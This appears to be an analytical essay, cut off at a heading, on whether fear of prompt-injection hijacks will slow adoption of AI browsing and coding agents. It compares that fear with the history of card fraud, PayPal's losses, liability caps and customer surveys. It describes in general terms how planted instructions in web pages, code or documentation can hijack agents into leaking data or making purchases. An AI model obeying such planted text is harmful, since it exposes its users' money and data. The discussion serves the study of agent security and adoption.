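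EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026) reported that by November, OpenAI was concentrating on helping ChatGPT's users find companies and products. The Walmart figures are observational, and shoppers who click through to a store may already be more likely to buy. Instant Checkout also differed from agentic browsing because shoppers bought through a built-in checkout, so no agent had to navigate a shop's website. It is evidence about whether people want to pay through a chatbot, but only indirect evidence about whether they fear that an agent will be hijacked.

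In September 2026 Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, began letting browser agents check out at all its eligible merchants, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Opens Store Checkouts to AI Agents* (2026). This removes an obstacle to buying through an agent, with or without approval, but it doesn't show how many shoppers want to buy that way.

Demand for agents that buy without approval is even harder to judge. If hardly anyone lets an agent buy unsupervised, that is partly because developers such as OpenAI build their agents to ask the user first.

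### Fear of hijacks, or nothing to use the agent for?

One explanation for this is that people don't trust agents. The Information's source gave another, that people "didn't quite know what to do" with a general-purpose browsing agent. If distrust is the main obstacle, a permanent flaw could hold adoption down indefinitely, unless refunds or other protections make up for it. If the main obstacle is a lack of good uses, adoption can rise as agents improve, even if hijacks continue.

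The decline of ChatGPT Agent fits the second explanation better. People afraid of attacks would mostly have avoided the agent from the start, but four million subscribers tried it and most then stopped. They could have become afraid later, after reading about an attack, but The Information does not mention security as a reason. Comet's users readily gave an agent access to their email, which is one of the riskier places to use one.

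Usage by occupation offers another rough test of whether knowing about prompt injection puts people off. People who work in digital technology are presumably more likely than average to have heard of it, but they used Comet's agent slightly more than other Comet users did. They accounted for 26.4 per cent of users, 27.7 per cent of those who had tried the agent and 29.6 per cent of agentic queries. They may also like new software more, or have more work that suits the agent, which could hide some reluctance.

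All of these people had already chosen to install an AI browser or pay for ChatGPT. Anyone too worried to do either is missing from the figures, so usage data tends to understate the effect of fear. Surveys of non-users could help measure that effect if they ask about more than security. Someone who has no use for an agent may still tick "security concerns" when a questionnaire offers it. It would be better to ask whether people would use an agent if a bank guaranteed to refund any loss.

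The strongest evidence for the security explanation is the gap between filling a basket and paying. Comet's users asked the agent to add goods to a basket at least four times as often as they asked it to buy them. Caution could explain this, but so could a wish to save time, since finding the right product can take an hour and paying takes a few seconds. Chrome has long filled in addresses and card details automatically, as Google's *The new era of browsing* points out. Yang and colleagues suggest that people may see no point in delegating what they can easily do themselves, and that irreversible or high-stakes tasks may require more trust and supervision.

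A company could test whether fear of losing money keeps users from letting an agent pay for things. It could promise a random half of its users a full refund for any purchase made by a hijacked agent, then compare how often each half let the agent pay. If the promise made no difference, that fear was probably not what held them back.

Insecurity can also reduce adoption by making agents less useful. Developers add confirmation requests and block some actions because agents can be hijacked, and an agent with the CaMeL defence completed fewer tasks than one without it. A user who gives up because the agent keeps asking for permission will probably say it was more trouble than it was worth, and may never have heard of prompt injection. Some of agents' apparent lack of usefulness is therefore a result of their insecurity.

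How much interruptions reduce an agent's usefulness depends on how much time it saves. All seven agents that Wang and colleagues tested could book a flight, shop and post in a forum on the researchers' simplified website, typically within three minutes. Many people could do the same tasks about as quickly themselves, so a couple of interruptions could use up whatever time the agent had saved. An agent could save more time on a ten-page school form, which may therefore be a better guide to where agents will catch on than a dinner-party shopping list.

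Consumer demand was weak in 2025 probably more because agents lacked compelling uses than because people feared hijacks. The evidence is one insider's account and some usage patterns, which justify only a moderate change to a forecast. We can also infer little from them about people who haven't yet been offered an agent, or about how users would react to a well-publicised theft.

### Employers have more reason to refuse

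Security concerns affect adoption more directly at work. In December 2025 Gartner, a technology research and advisory firm, recommended that companies block AI browsers until they could manage the risks adequately. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists risks including prompt injection, theft of login details through fake websites, agents that reason badly or buy the wrong thing at the company's expense, and employees who have an agent complete their cybersecurity training for them.

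Even this advice is only partly about hijacks, because a complete fix for prompt injection would leave some of those problems in place. It also doesn't show how many employers followed it. But companies do have reason to be stricter than individuals. A hijacked agent at work could expose customers' data as well as the employee's own, and the security chief who allowed the agent would take the blame but get little credit for the time it saved other employees.

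About 30 per cent of agentic queries on Comet were for professional purposes, even though the study excluded business accounts. Some of these users were probably self-employed, and others may have been using personal accounts for their employer's work. Company bans on agents could therefore affect a substantial part of the demand, and the 30 per cent figure may understate how much companies would use agents if they allowed them. Bans might also lead some employees to use agents secretly.

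Despite Gartner's advice, Google announced its auto browse agent for workplaces in 2026, along with a $6-a-month version of Chrome that lets employers mask sensitive data and control how staff use AI, according to The Next Web. If enough employers accept such controls as adequate, Gartner's condition will have been met without a fix for prompt injection, and the flaw will have delayed workplace adoption but not prevented it.

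### Why programmers went ahead

Coding agents have much the same weakness. They read documentation, bug reports and other people's code, any of which can contain planted instructions, and they can run commands on a programmer's computer. In Anthropic's harshest coding test, most attacks succeeded until the company added safeguards. Programmers nevertheless seem to have adopted these agents faster than the public has adopted browsing agents. Yang and colleagues found little research on how people use agents in practice, and it typically dealt with specific uses such as coding.

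This makes it hard to argue that people will refuse any agent that strangers can sometimes hijack. But browsing agents may not spread as quickly, because coding differs in ways that make the same flaw easier to tolerate. One difference is that the benefit is larger. An agent that writes and tests software can save hours of expensive work, while one that compares hotels may save its user twenty minutes. If hijacks were equally common and harmful in both cases, the programmer would still have much more reason to accept them.

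Programmers are also more likely to notice when something has gone wrong, because they can read what the agent wrote. They can also restrict which files and websites it can reach. Most people who ask an agent to book a hotel have no comparable way to check why it chose that one. Comet's figures suggest that coding is mostly a separate market from browsing, since programming made up only 3.7 per cent of the browser's agentic queries even though more than a quarter of its users worked in digital technology.

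Supervision may be the most important difference between coding agents and browsing agents. A programmer can run a coding agent on a copy of the project, test the result, have a colleague review it and go back to the earlier version if it is bad. These checks don't catch everything, and they don't help if the agent has already sent a password to a stranger. But they let people use an unreliable agent for a lot of work, because they can check the work before it takes effect. A user can't take back an email once a browsing agent has sent it. When shopping, though, an agent can fill a basket and leave the user to check it and pay. Comet's users seem to have shopped roughly this way.

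## How did card payments and online banking grow while fraud continued?

Early credit cards had much weaker checks than coding agents, whose work programmers can check before it takes effect. The bank that first issued the cards on a large scale soon had serious losses, yet people kept using them. PayPal and online banking later also grew despite fraud. The total stolen was often large, but after some bad early periods it stayed small compared with the total paid.

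### Credit cards by post

On 18 September 1958, Bank of America mailed unsolicited BankAmericard credit cards to 60,000 residents of Fresno, California. More than 300 merchants had already agreed to accept the card, according to Banker & Tradesman's *This Month in History*. A new card needs both shops that accept it and customers who carry it, and neither group wants to join before the other. The mailing got around this problem by giving cards to thousands of customers at once.

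Thirteen months later the bank had issued 2 million cards and signed up 20,000 merchants. It had also badly misjudged the risks, according to *History of the Credit Card* (2019), by the venture-capital firm a16z. Joe Williams, who devised the card, had assumed that late payments would never exceed 4 per cent, but they exceeded 20 per cent. Criminals learned to copy the cards, and Williams quit less than two years after the mailing. The bank persisted, and the card, later renamed Visa, became profitable within a few years.

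Most of the trouble in Fresno was bad debt, and a16z gives no figure for fraud alone. The bank also charged merchants 6 per cent of each sale, which helped to pay for its mistakes. Fresno is therefore good evidence that a rich company can survive a disastrous launch, but it is weak evidence of how much fraud customers will tolerate. Receiving a card in the post also doesn't mean that someone used it. The same caution applies to Google's agent in Chrome, which reaches people through a browser they already have.

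### Fraud per $100

Card fraud cost $33.41 billion worldwide in 2024, according to *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026), a press release from the Nilson Report, a trade publication that surveys the card industry. That was 6.43 cents for every $100 paid or withdrawn by card. The publication expects total losses to rise over the next decade and losses per $100 to fall.

| Year | Card payments and withdrawals | Fraud losses | Losses per $100 |
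|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $51.4 trillion | $33.8 billion | 6.6 cents |
| 2024 | $51.9 trillion | $33.4 billion | 6.4 cents |
| 2030 (projected) | $70.7 trillion | $41.1 billion | 5.8 cents |
| 2034 (projected) | $84.8 trillion | $48.5 billion | 5.7 cents |

The US had 26 per cent of the world's card volume in 2024 but 42 per cent of the fraud losses. That is about 10 cents per $100, twice the rate in the rest of the world. Americans still use their cards, so people evidently tolerate fraud rates well above the world average, at least when someone else usually covers the loss.

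European data cover a longer period. The card fraud rate was highest in 2008, at 4.8 cents per €100 of card payments, according to the European Central Bank (ECB). The ECB's *Card fraud in Europe declined notably in 2021* reports that the rate fell to 2.8 cents in 2021. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the ECB and the European Banking Authority, gives a rate of 3.3 cents for 2024.

The 2024 rate is not directly comparable with the lower one for 2021, because the 2021 rate includes cash withdrawals, which have less fraud, and the 2024 rate leaves them out. Adding them back brings the 2024 rate to roughly 2.7 cents, about the same as in 2021. This comparison is still loose, because the older figures came from card networks and the newer ones from banks and other payment firms, in a slightly different set of countries. The European rate has clearly fallen since 2008, but it may have stopped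 falling.

### PayPal's worst summer

PayPal launched in October 1999 and let people with email addresses send money to each other. It had 12,000 users at the start of 2000 and 2.2 million accounts six months later. Thieves soon began using it too, and stolen card numbers cost the company $5.7 million between July and October 2000, according to PayPal's *Form S-1* (2001), filed before it sold shares to the public.

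When a cardholder disputed a payment, PayPal was liable for the whole amount. It also risked losing access to cards. In late 2000, Mastercard threatened to cut PayPal off unless it changed some of its practices immediately, and later fined it for excessive chargebacks. In STVP's *Coping with Fraud* (2024), a talk at Stanford, a speaker from PayPal recalls that losses were once so high that Visa also had the right to cut the company off.

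PayPal's filings show the losses almost quarter by quarter. These losses include those from disputes with sellers and payments from empty bank accounts as well as theft, so they somewhat overstate the fraud rate.

| Period | Payments | Losses | Losses per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2000 | $46 million | $0.01 million | $0.03 |
| April–June 2000 | $249 million | $1.3 million | $0.54 |
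| July–September 2000 | $423 million | $5.4 million | $1.28 |
| October–December 2000 | $544 million | $4.2 million | $0.78 |
| January–March 2001 | $643 million | $3.1 million | $0.48 |
| April–June 2001 | $747 million | $2.4 million | $0.33 |
| July–December 2001 | $2,130 million | $9.2 million | $0.43 |

PayPal's total losses rose from $11.0 million in 2000 to $14.8 million in 2001, but payments grew faster, from $1.26 billion to $3.52 billion. As a result, losses fell from 87 cents to 42 cents per $100 of payments, according to PayPal's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2002).

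Total fraud losses are payments multiplied by the loss rate. Payments were 2.79 times as large in 2001 as in 2000, and the loss rate was 0.48 times as high, so total losses rose by 34 per cent (2.79 × 0.48 = 1.34). Total losses rise whenever payments grow by a larger factor than the loss rate falls, which is common in a young payment system even when its security is improving quickly.

### Who notices which number

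A payment processor has to watch its loss rate because it earns a percentage of each payment. In 2001, PayPal collected about $2.87 in fees per $100 of payments and spent $1.35 on processing. After losses of 42 cents, it had about $1.10 left for everything else. At the summer 2000 loss rate of $1.28, it would have had only 24 cents left. PayPal's banks also watched the rate, and its contract let them demand a cash reserve if chargebacks exceeded 1 per cent of its card payments.

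News reports tend to give total card fraud losses rather than the fraud rate. According to extracts on the Nilson Report's *News & Events* page, CNBC reported in May 2026 that losses would rise from $33.41 billion in 2024 to $41.06 billion by 2030, and in June the Washington Post called the 2024 figure "staggering". Neither extract mentions that the fraud rate fell in 2024 and that total losses fell by 1.2 per cent.

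Users notice whether a thief has used their own card or a friend's, and how hard it was to get the money back, but they don't see either of these numbers. In the European figures for 2024, about one card payment in 6,500 was fraudulent. Someone who pays by card 500 times a year would encounter fraud about once in 13 years if it were spread evenly among cardholders. In a British survey by Which?, 14 per cent of adults had been affected in the past two years, which suggests a similar frequency.

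The public will probably hear about hijacked agents long before anyone can calculate how often this happens. If agentic browsing grows quickly, total reported losses could rise every year even as each errand becomes safer. A forecaster who saw only the headlines would wrongly conclude that the product was failing. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a low average loss can hide large losses for a few people.

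### Scoring payments in seconds

PayPal first responded to the fraud by finding out who its customers were. To verify a bank account, it made two deposits of between 1 and 99 cents and asked the user to enter the amounts. A thief who knew the account number but couldn't see the statement had one chance in 9,801 of guessing both. PayPal let verified users pay from their bank accounts and removed some of their spending limits. The share of accounts that were verified rose from under 2 per cent in June 2000 to 27 per cent by March 2001.

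The company also wrote its own detection software. One system, IGOR, searched accounts and payments for suspicious patterns once stolen money was inside PayPal. Another, ILYA, helped stop such money from entering or leaving. PayPal attributed the fall in losses to its tools and its fraud team. They probably explain much of it, but customers were also moving from credit cards to bank accounts, which PayPal encouraged partly because card payments cost it more. Cards funded 81 per cent of payments in the spring of 2000 and just over 50 per cent a year later.

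Banks and card networks use the same basic method to detect fraud. In the seconds before a bank approves or declines a payment, software compares it with the customer's past spending and with known frauds. The software may consider the amount, shop, country and device, which it combines into a score. If the score is above a threshold, the bank declines the payment or asks for more proof of identity. Engineers later learn from chargebacks which approved payments were fraudulent, and use those cases to improve the software.

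Because fraud is rare, even an accurate detection system flags mostly genuine payments. Suppose one payment in 6,500 is fraudulent, and a system catches every fraudulent payment while wrongly flagging only one genuine payment in 1,000. It would still stop six or seven genuine payments for each fraudulent one. Lowering the threshold for flagging payments catches more fraud but annoys more customers, so banks knowingly let some fraud through. In 2023, the British banking industry stopped 64p of every £1 that criminals tried to take through unauthorised fraud, according to Which?'s *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023*.

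In June 2001, PayPal raised the amount that a new, unverified user could send by card from $250 to $1,000 and warned investors that losses might increase. It had evidently decided that easier payments were worth some additional fraud. Losses rose from 33 cents per $100 in the second quarter to 43 cents in the second half of the year, though expansion abroad may have contributed.

Agents could make fraud scoring harder because they may shop at odd hours, in unfamiliar shops and faster than their owners would, all of which can resemble theft. The Nilson Report's *Darwinium Fights Cyber Fraud from Generative AI* names cardholders' use of buying agents as a new factor in the industry's efforts against fraud. Darwinium, a security company that reviews 250 million transactions a month, has found that criminals' agents behave differently from those of real buyers, according to the Nilson Report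 (2026). That difference may help against thieves who run their own agents, but a hijacked agent is harder to detect because it belongs to a real buyer and may behave normally until it reaches the planted text.

Banks also learn about hijacks less reliably than about stolen cards. Cardholders have an obvious reason to report a strange charge, but a bank can't learn from a hijack that nobody notices.

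### Chips, and the thieves who moved online

The data on a magnetic stripe is the same for every payment, so a thief who copies it can make a working card. A chip instead uses a secret key to produce a new code for each payment. A thief who records one code can't reuse it, and the key is very hard to extract.

Chips only help if shops have terminals that can read them. Shops had to pay for these terminals, but most of the savings went to the banks that issued the cards, since they normally bore the cost of counterfeits. To give shops a reason to replace their old terminals, card networks introduced a liability shift. Under this rule, if a criminal uses a counterfeit copy of a chip card at a shop that can read only stripes, the shop's bank bears the loss and usually passes it on to the shop. The networks introduced the rule for most American shops in October 2015, about a decade after Europe.

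In Europe, fraud with counterfeit cards at shops and cash machines fell by 37 per cent in 2020 and by another 42 per cent in 2021. By 2021 it made up only 3 per cent of cash-machine fraud. Part of the fall was due to the pandemic, because people travelled less and criminals often use copied cards abroad. But the ECB attributes the near-disappearance of counterfeiting to the worldwide spread of chip terminals. That seems right, because a copied magnetic stripe is of little use at terminals that require the chip.

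A card's chip doesn't protect payments on a website, where the customer only types in numbers, so shops developed other checks. One compares the billing address the customer enters with the one the bank holds. Another uses the security code, the short number printed on the card. This code is not stored on the magnetic stripe, and merchants may not keep it after the payment, so a thief who steals a shop's customer records should not find it. Both checks fail if the customer enters the address and code on a fake shop's website.

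Card fraud has become concentrated online. In 2024, remote payments, mostly over the internet, made up 28 per cent of European card spending and 83 per cent of card fraud. The fraud rate was 9.1 cents per €100 for remote payments and 0.7 cents for payments in person. The online share of fraud has grown partly because stopping counterfeit cards has reduced fraud in shops.

The move online can also raise the overall fraud rate even when neither remote nor in-person payments become riskier. Between early 2022 and late 2024, the remote share of European card spending rose from 22 to 28 per cent. If both fraud rates had stayed at their 2024 levels, that shift alone would have raised the overall rate from about 2.5 to 3.1 cents per €100 spent. Similarly, if users of agents move from comparing hotels to paying for them, average losses could rise even as every task becomes safer.

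Online shopping has nevertheless become much safer. The PayPal speaker at Stanford put average online losses in 2001 at about $1 per $100. European remote payments now lose about a tenth of that, and AusPayNet's *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot* reports losses of 7.5 cents per $100 when Australians buy online from domestic shops. The 2001 figure is one insider's recollection and covers different countries, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but differences in definitions are unlikely to fully explain a tenfold gap.

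European law now requires strong customer authentication for many online payments, which means two separate proofs of identity, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. For remote payments, the code must also be tied to the amount and the payee, so a criminal can't use a code for a €40 book to send €400 elsewhere. Online card fraud fell by 12 per cent in 2021, when the rule had come fully into force, even though card spending rose by 12 per cent.

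Thieves then looked for payments without these checks. The European fraud rate is about 17 times higher for payments involving a party outside the European Economic Area, where the rule may not apply, than for domestic payments. In Australia, purchases from overseas websites make up 3 per cent of card spending but 52 per cent of card fraud.

Which? found that one-time passcodes deterred British card fraudsters only briefly. By 2025, criminals were tricking people into revealing these codes and using them to add stolen cards to digital wallets, according to UK Finance (2026). Cases of online and other remote card fraud rose by 13 per cent that year to 3.2 million, while losses rose by only 3 per cent. Total fraud losses on British cards were £594.9 million, below the £620.6 million lost in 2019, according to Business Quarter's *UK card fraud losses rise to £594.9m* (2026).

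The card industry never found a permanent solution. It kept replacing defences as criminals got around them, and losses stayed affordable. Agent developers may be able to do the same, but they should expect attackers to shift to other targets. If spending limits make it unprofitable to steal money through an agent, attackers may have it leak private data instead, which a chargeback can't reverse.

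### Online banking and the deceived customer

Online banking was a novelty in the late 1990s and is now routine for most adults in Britain and much of Europe. It spread even though criminals were able from early on to steal passwords with fake emails and malicious software. In Britain, remote banking fraud, in which a criminal breaks into someone's account online, by phone or through an app, cost £104.4 million in 2025. Losses fell by 27 per cent that year while cases rose by 11 per cent to 37,646, so the average theft shrank from about £4,200 to £2,800. Banks seem to have become better at limiting the damage without keeping more criminals out. OpenAI now hopes to do something similar with hijacked agents.

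The European figures cover bank transfers of all kinds, nearly all of them made remotely. Fraudulent transfers came to €2.5 billion in 2024, 24 per cent more than the year before, but that was only about 0.1 cents per €100 transferred. The rate is low partly because businesses make very large transfers, so it is a poor guide to a household's risk. The average fraudulent transfer was €2,155, which would hurt many families far more than the average fraudulent card payment of €76.

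Whether banking has become safer can depend on whether fraud is measured by value or by number of transactions. Use of instant transfers, which arrive within seconds, grew quickly between the first half of 2022 and the second half of 2024, even as fraud became more frequent. Their total value rose by 74 per cent and the value of fraud by 59 per cent, so the fraud rate by value fell. But the number of transfers rose by 98 per cent and the number of frauds by 175 per cent, so each transfer was more likely to be fraudulent, though the average fraud involved a smaller sum.

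Fraud has also shifted towards manipulating account holders into paying, which accounted for 65 per cent of the value of fraudulent transfers in 2023 and 74 per cent in 2024. Stronger authentication doesn't stop this, since the real customer passes the check. Transfers with strong authentication have a higher fraud rate than those without it. The EBA and ECB think this is because banks apply the check to larger and riskier payments, though deceived customers presumably contribute.

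A hijacked agent is more like a deceived customer than a password thief. It works in an account where the user has already logged in, so identity checks may not detect anything wrong. Fraud that deceives customers is the kind in these figures that banks have had the most trouble reducing, and it is probably the best guide to how their existing defences would cope with agents.

### What the figures leave out

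Fraud statistics leave out some of the harm. The Nilson Report counts losses to card issuers, merchants and payment processors. It excludes money that customers never get back, genuine sales that a bank's software blocked, and the wages of everyone who works on fraud. Some victims don't notice small charges, and in the Which? survey, a quarter of victims didn't know how the fraud had happened.

Statisticians also revise their figures, sometimes by enough to change the apparent trend. MoneyAge's *Over £1.1bn stolen through fraud in 2024* gives UK Finance's original count of unauthorised fraud that year as 3.13 million cases. In 2026, UK Finance reported 3.81 million cases for 2025 and called this an 11 per cent rise, which implies that it had revised the 2024 count to about 3.4 million. Comparing the two original announcements would instead give a rise of 22 per cent.

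The hardest part is working out why people adopted these systems. Bank of America sent people cards they hadn't asked for, a practice that US law later banned. PayPal paid new users $5 to $10 to join and the same amount for recruiting a friend. It spent about $21 million on promotion and marketing in 2000, nearly twice what it lost to fraud and disputes. It was also far more convenient than posting a cheque to a stranger, and by the end of 2001 about 71 per cent of eBay auctions accepted it. PayPal might therefore have grown even if its users had been quite worried about fraud.

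PayPal kept attracting customers during its worst fraud losses. Payments rose by 29 per cent between the third and fourth quarters of 2000, while Mastercard was threatening to cut the company off. But few users had much reason to leave, because PayPal absorbed most of the cost and legal limits on customer losses protected many of them. PayPal also believed that fraud had driven several competitors out of business or forced them to cut back, and these growth figures exclude those competitors' customers.

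Growth also attracts thieves because there is more money to steal. Fraud and adoption can therefore rise together even if fraud deters people. PayPal might have grown faster without fraud, but requiring every user to prove their identity on the first day might have slowed its growth.

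## Did capping customers' losses cause the growth?

When PayPal launched, American law had limited cardholders' losses for almost thirty years. But Americans had taken up cards in large numbers before they had much protection, and Britons had done the same with cash machines. The history therefore gives weaker support than one might expect to the idea that such limits made insecure cards acceptable, and that agentic browsing needs similar protection before it can spread. The best evidence in favour of limits concerns their effect on banks.

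### From $50 to nothing

A loss cap is a legal or contractual limit on what a customer pays when fraud occurs. Congress set one for American credit cards in 1970. If a thief uses a stolen card, the cardholder owes at most $50, and nothing for purchases made after the cardholder reports the theft. The same law banned unsolicited cards like the ones Bank of America had mailed to Fresno.

Debit cards and other electronic transfers came under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. Its limits on customers' losses depend on how quickly the customer reports the problem, as Thomson Reuters explains.

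| When the customer reports the theft | Most the customer can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days | $500 |
| After 60 days | No fixed limit |

The two days start when the customer learns that the card is missing, and the 60 days start when the bank sends a statement showing the theft. Customers therefore have a reason to read their statements. They also have more at stake than credit card users, because a debit card thief takes money from the customer's own account, and the customer goes without it until the bank repays it.

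Around 2000, Visa and Mastercard went further than the law and promised that American cardholders would pay nothing for unauthorised purchases. These "zero liability" promises have conditions, such as taking reasonable care of the card, but for most victims they eliminated what was already a small loss.

### Why a cap might matter

A cap could encourage adoption by making customers less afraid. It could also make the product safer, because it moves losses to a company that can reduce them.

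Suppose a bank has a million cardholders, thieves steal from one in 1,000 of them each year, and the average thief spends $500. Without a cap, the cardholders bear the whole $500,000 loss. Capping each victim's loss at $50 shifts $450,000 of that to the bank. A detection system that halved the thefts would then save the bank $225,000 a year, so it would be worth buying if it cost $200,000 a year. Without the cap, the system would save the bank nothing, and the bank would buy it only to keep its customers happy.

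Customers can look after their cards, but they can't buy such a system for themselves, because only the bank sees enough payments to recognise a thief's habits.

Real incentives are weaker than in this example because banks pass many losses on to merchants through chargebacks. The US has had caps for decades and still has twice the card fraud rate of the rest of the world, so a cap doesn't guarantee low fraud.

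These two effects should produce different evidence. If caps work by reducing fear, more people should use a payment system once they learn about its cap. But if they work by changing what banks do, fraud should fall even when most customers have never heard of the cap.

### Cards spread before the cap

American banks mailed tens of millions of unsolicited credit cards between 1966 and 1970 (Vanatta, 2024, *Plastic Capitalism*). The chairman of one Chicago bank said in 1967 that its card could not have launched successfully if the bank had waited for people to apply. Federal law did not then cap the recipients' losses.

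By 1970, the year Congress set the $50 limit, 16 per cent of American families had a bank credit card and 51 per cent had a credit card of some kind, including those from shops and petrol companies, according to Federal Reserve figures that News On 6 (2000) reported.

The share of families with a bank card rose to 43 per cent in 1983 and 68 per cent in 1998. The cap may have helped, but growth didn't noticeably speed up when it came in. In September 1972, Brimmer (1972), a governor of the Federal Reserve, observed that card lending had settled to a "more tranquil pace" after several years of vigorous growth. He attributed the slowdown partly to the recession of 1970–71 and partly to the market approaching maturity in some parts of the country.

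A rival explanation for the later growth, given in The Week's *A brief history of credit cards*, is a 1978 Supreme Court ruling that let national banks charge customers in any state the interest rates allowed in the bank's home state. Lending by card became more profitable, and banks offered cards to more people. But the article supports this with the rise from 16 to 43 per cent between 1970 and 1983, and most of that period came before the ruling. Two figures thirteen years apart can't separate the effects of the ruling from those of the cap.

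The timing is even harder to interpret because the 1970 law banned unsolicited cards, the banks' fastest way of finding customers, just as the cap gave customers more protection. Growth could have slowed after 1970 even if the cap was attracting people.

Credit cards began to spread before losses were capped, so a cap wasn't needed to get them started. Two-thirds of American families had bank cards by 1998, too early for zero liability to have contributed much. The $50 limit may still have prevented a backlash. Thieves could steal unsolicited cards from the post and run up bills in the names of people who had never seen the cards, and a public that had to pay those bills might have turned against cards altogether.

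### Phantom withdrawals in Britain and America

Comparing the United States and Britain avoids some of these problems, because people in both countries were using similar cash machines at about the same time. In the early 1980s and 1990s, American and British banks treated complaints about these machines very differently.

In 1980, a New York court heard the case of Dorothy Judd, who wanted Citibank to refund a withdrawal she said she had not made. Citibank argued that its systems could not have made a mistake. The judge believed Judd, since no customer could prove that they had. According to *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, American rules later required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove that the customer was committing fraud.

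British customers had no such right. When they complained of "phantom withdrawals", their banks told them they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative must have used the card. Hundreds of them sued in a group action that began in 1992. Anderson advised these customers as an expert, so he was not a neutral observer, but the job gave him access to former bank employees and victims' statements.

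He argued that the British approach made the banks worse at security. Staff who stole from customers' accounts had little fear of being caught, because the bank would blame the customer. Banks also kept no central record of complaints, so they couldn't look for patterns. They did notice that most disputed withdrawals took place near the customer's home or work, and concluded that customers were being careless, but thefts by staff at the local branch would produce the same pattern.

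Changes in the official error rate show how little the banks knew. In June 1992, a British minister put it at no more than two in three million withdrawals. Under pressure from the court case, the official figure rose to one in 250,000, then one in 100,000, and then one in 34,000, about 44 times the original. Anderson guessed one in 10,000. At that rate, someone who used a cash machine every week for fifty years would have roughly a one in four chance of at least one wrong withdrawal.

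Anderson thought the duty to refund had encouraged American banks to adopt encryption and install cameras. This is good evidence for the effect of liability on banks, but it would be stronger if he had given comparable fraud rates for the two countries.

Cash machines evidently did not need a right to a refund to become popular. The British made about three million cash-machine transactions a day in 1992, or about 19 a year for every person in the country, while their banks were denying that anything could go wrong. A right to a refund might have made the machines more popular still, but people who needed cash on a Sunday had few alternatives.

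Anderson noted in another paper that British banks later limited customers' liability for cash-machine fraud to £50. By then the machines were part of everyday life.

### How many people does fear keep away?

Surveys measure fear more directly. The largest analysis is *Measuring the Influence of Perceived Cybercrime Risk on Online Service Avoidance* (Riek, Böhme and Moore, 2015). It uses a face-to-face survey of 26,593 people in all 27 European Union countries, conducted in March 2012. Leaving out people who did not use the internet and some incomplete answers reduced the sample to 17,773 cases.

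Of these internet users, 18 per cent said concern about cybercrime made them less likely to shop online, 15 per cent less likely to bank online, and 37 per cent less likely to put personal information online.

The researchers then found that people who worried more about crimes such as identity theft and online fraud were only slightly more likely to avoid each service. On a scale where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one, the link between perceived risk and avoidance was 0.167 for shopping, 0.093 for banking and 0.061 for sharing personal information.

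Worry makes a difference, but most people who worry a lot carry on shopping and banking online. On the usual reading of these coefficients, someone who worries more than about five in six internet users do would have about a 22 per cent chance of being less likely to shop online, compared with 17 or 18 per cent for someone with average worries. For banking, the chances would be about 17 per cent for the more worried person and 15 per cent for the average one.

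Confidence seems to affect people's willingness to bank online more than experience of crime does. Cybercrime made 9 per cent of people who felt very confident about buying and banking online less likely to bank online, compared with 24 per cent of those who did not feel confident at all. Yet the very confident group reported more cybercrime, probably because they spent more time online.

Riek and colleagues measured all of this at one time, so they cannot show that fear caused people to stay away. Someone who dislikes online banking for other reasons may also find it frightening. The survey also had no questions about how useful or easy to use people found these services, though other research suggests both are important. And people who say they are "less likely" to shop online may not actually shop less.

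Some of these problems lead to overestimates of the effect of fear, but leaving out the 8,583 people who didn't use the internet at all could lead to an underestimate if fear of crime kept some of them offline.

A follow-up study, *Analyzing Persistent Impact of Cybercrime on the Societal Level* (Riek, Abramova and Böhme, 2017), compared three surveys from 2012 to 2014. People who perceived more risk were still more likely to avoid online shopping and banking. But across Europe as a whole, concern about cybercrime and use of these services both rose. This may be partly because worried people avoided unfamiliar websites but kept using the ones they knew.

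Research outside Europe has been less clear. In a Canadian survey, Abdulai (2022) could not establish whether victims of cybercrime later avoided online services.

European law already limited most customers' losses from a stolen card to €150 when the 2012 survey took place, so Riek and colleagues measured the fear that remained despite a cap. Some people presumably didn't know about the limit or didn't trust their bank to honour it, and others worried about things that a refund doesn't fix, such as a stolen identity. We can't tell from the survey how many more people would have stayed away without the cap.

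### What customers do after a theft

Bank records show what people did. In *Security, Fraudulent transactions and Customer Loyalty* (2016), Somanchi and Telang studied about 500,000 customers of a large American bank between 2008 and 2013. They compared customers who reported an unauthorised payment with similar customers who had not, and counted how many in each group closed all their accounts within six months.

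| Customers | Number | Share who left within six months |
|---|---|---|
| No reported fraud | 59,764 | 3.8% |
| Unauthorised payment, bank gave a refund | 20,104 | 6.7% |
| Merchant gave a refund | 3,034 | 5.7% |
| Bank ruled the payment valid and refused a refund | 1,962 | 13.1% |

Customers who didn't get their money back were about twice as likely to leave as those who did, which suggests that refunds keep people in the system after a theft. But the bank refused refunds when it thought the payment was genuine, so the customers it refused probably include some who had forgotten a purchase or made a false claim, and they may have been more likely to leave anyway.

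Somanchi and Telang's second test compared victims only with other victims who stayed longer. The effects shrank to 1 percentage point for a refunded unauthorised payment and 2.7 points for a refused claim. On either measure, more than nine in ten refunded victims stayed for at least six months.

A refund doesn't fully restore trust, however. The same researchers and the marketing scholar Vamsi Kanuri later analysed 422,953 customers of a major American bank, of whom 22,953 had experienced a single fraud. Every victim got a refund, but the bank identified the culprit in only about 13 per cent of cases, according to Kanuri's *Customers can become more loyal if their banks solve fraud cases*. Victims were 40 per cent more likely to leave than customers who had never experienced fraud if the bank did not identify the culprit. *Banks that identify fraudsters increase loyalty, retain more defrauded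 customers* (Roddel, 2025) reports that they were 62 per cent less likely to leave if it did.

The 40 per cent is a relative increase, so if 4 per cent of customers would have left anyway, another 1.6 per cent left because of the fraud. The two studies also differ on who reacts most strongly, with the earlier one finding larger effects among long-standing customers and the later one among new customers.

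Most of the victims who left their bank presumably opened an account elsewhere and kept using cards, so the studies are better evidence about competition between banks than about adoption. Other victims keep their cards but change their habits. In *Detection and Impact of Debit/Credit Card Fraud* (2024), a survey of victims, 13 said they had stopped saving their card details in online accounts, and only one had cut down on online shopping. These numbers are tiny, but the pattern matters for agents because an agent that pays for things needs access to a card.

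### Britain makes banks refund scams

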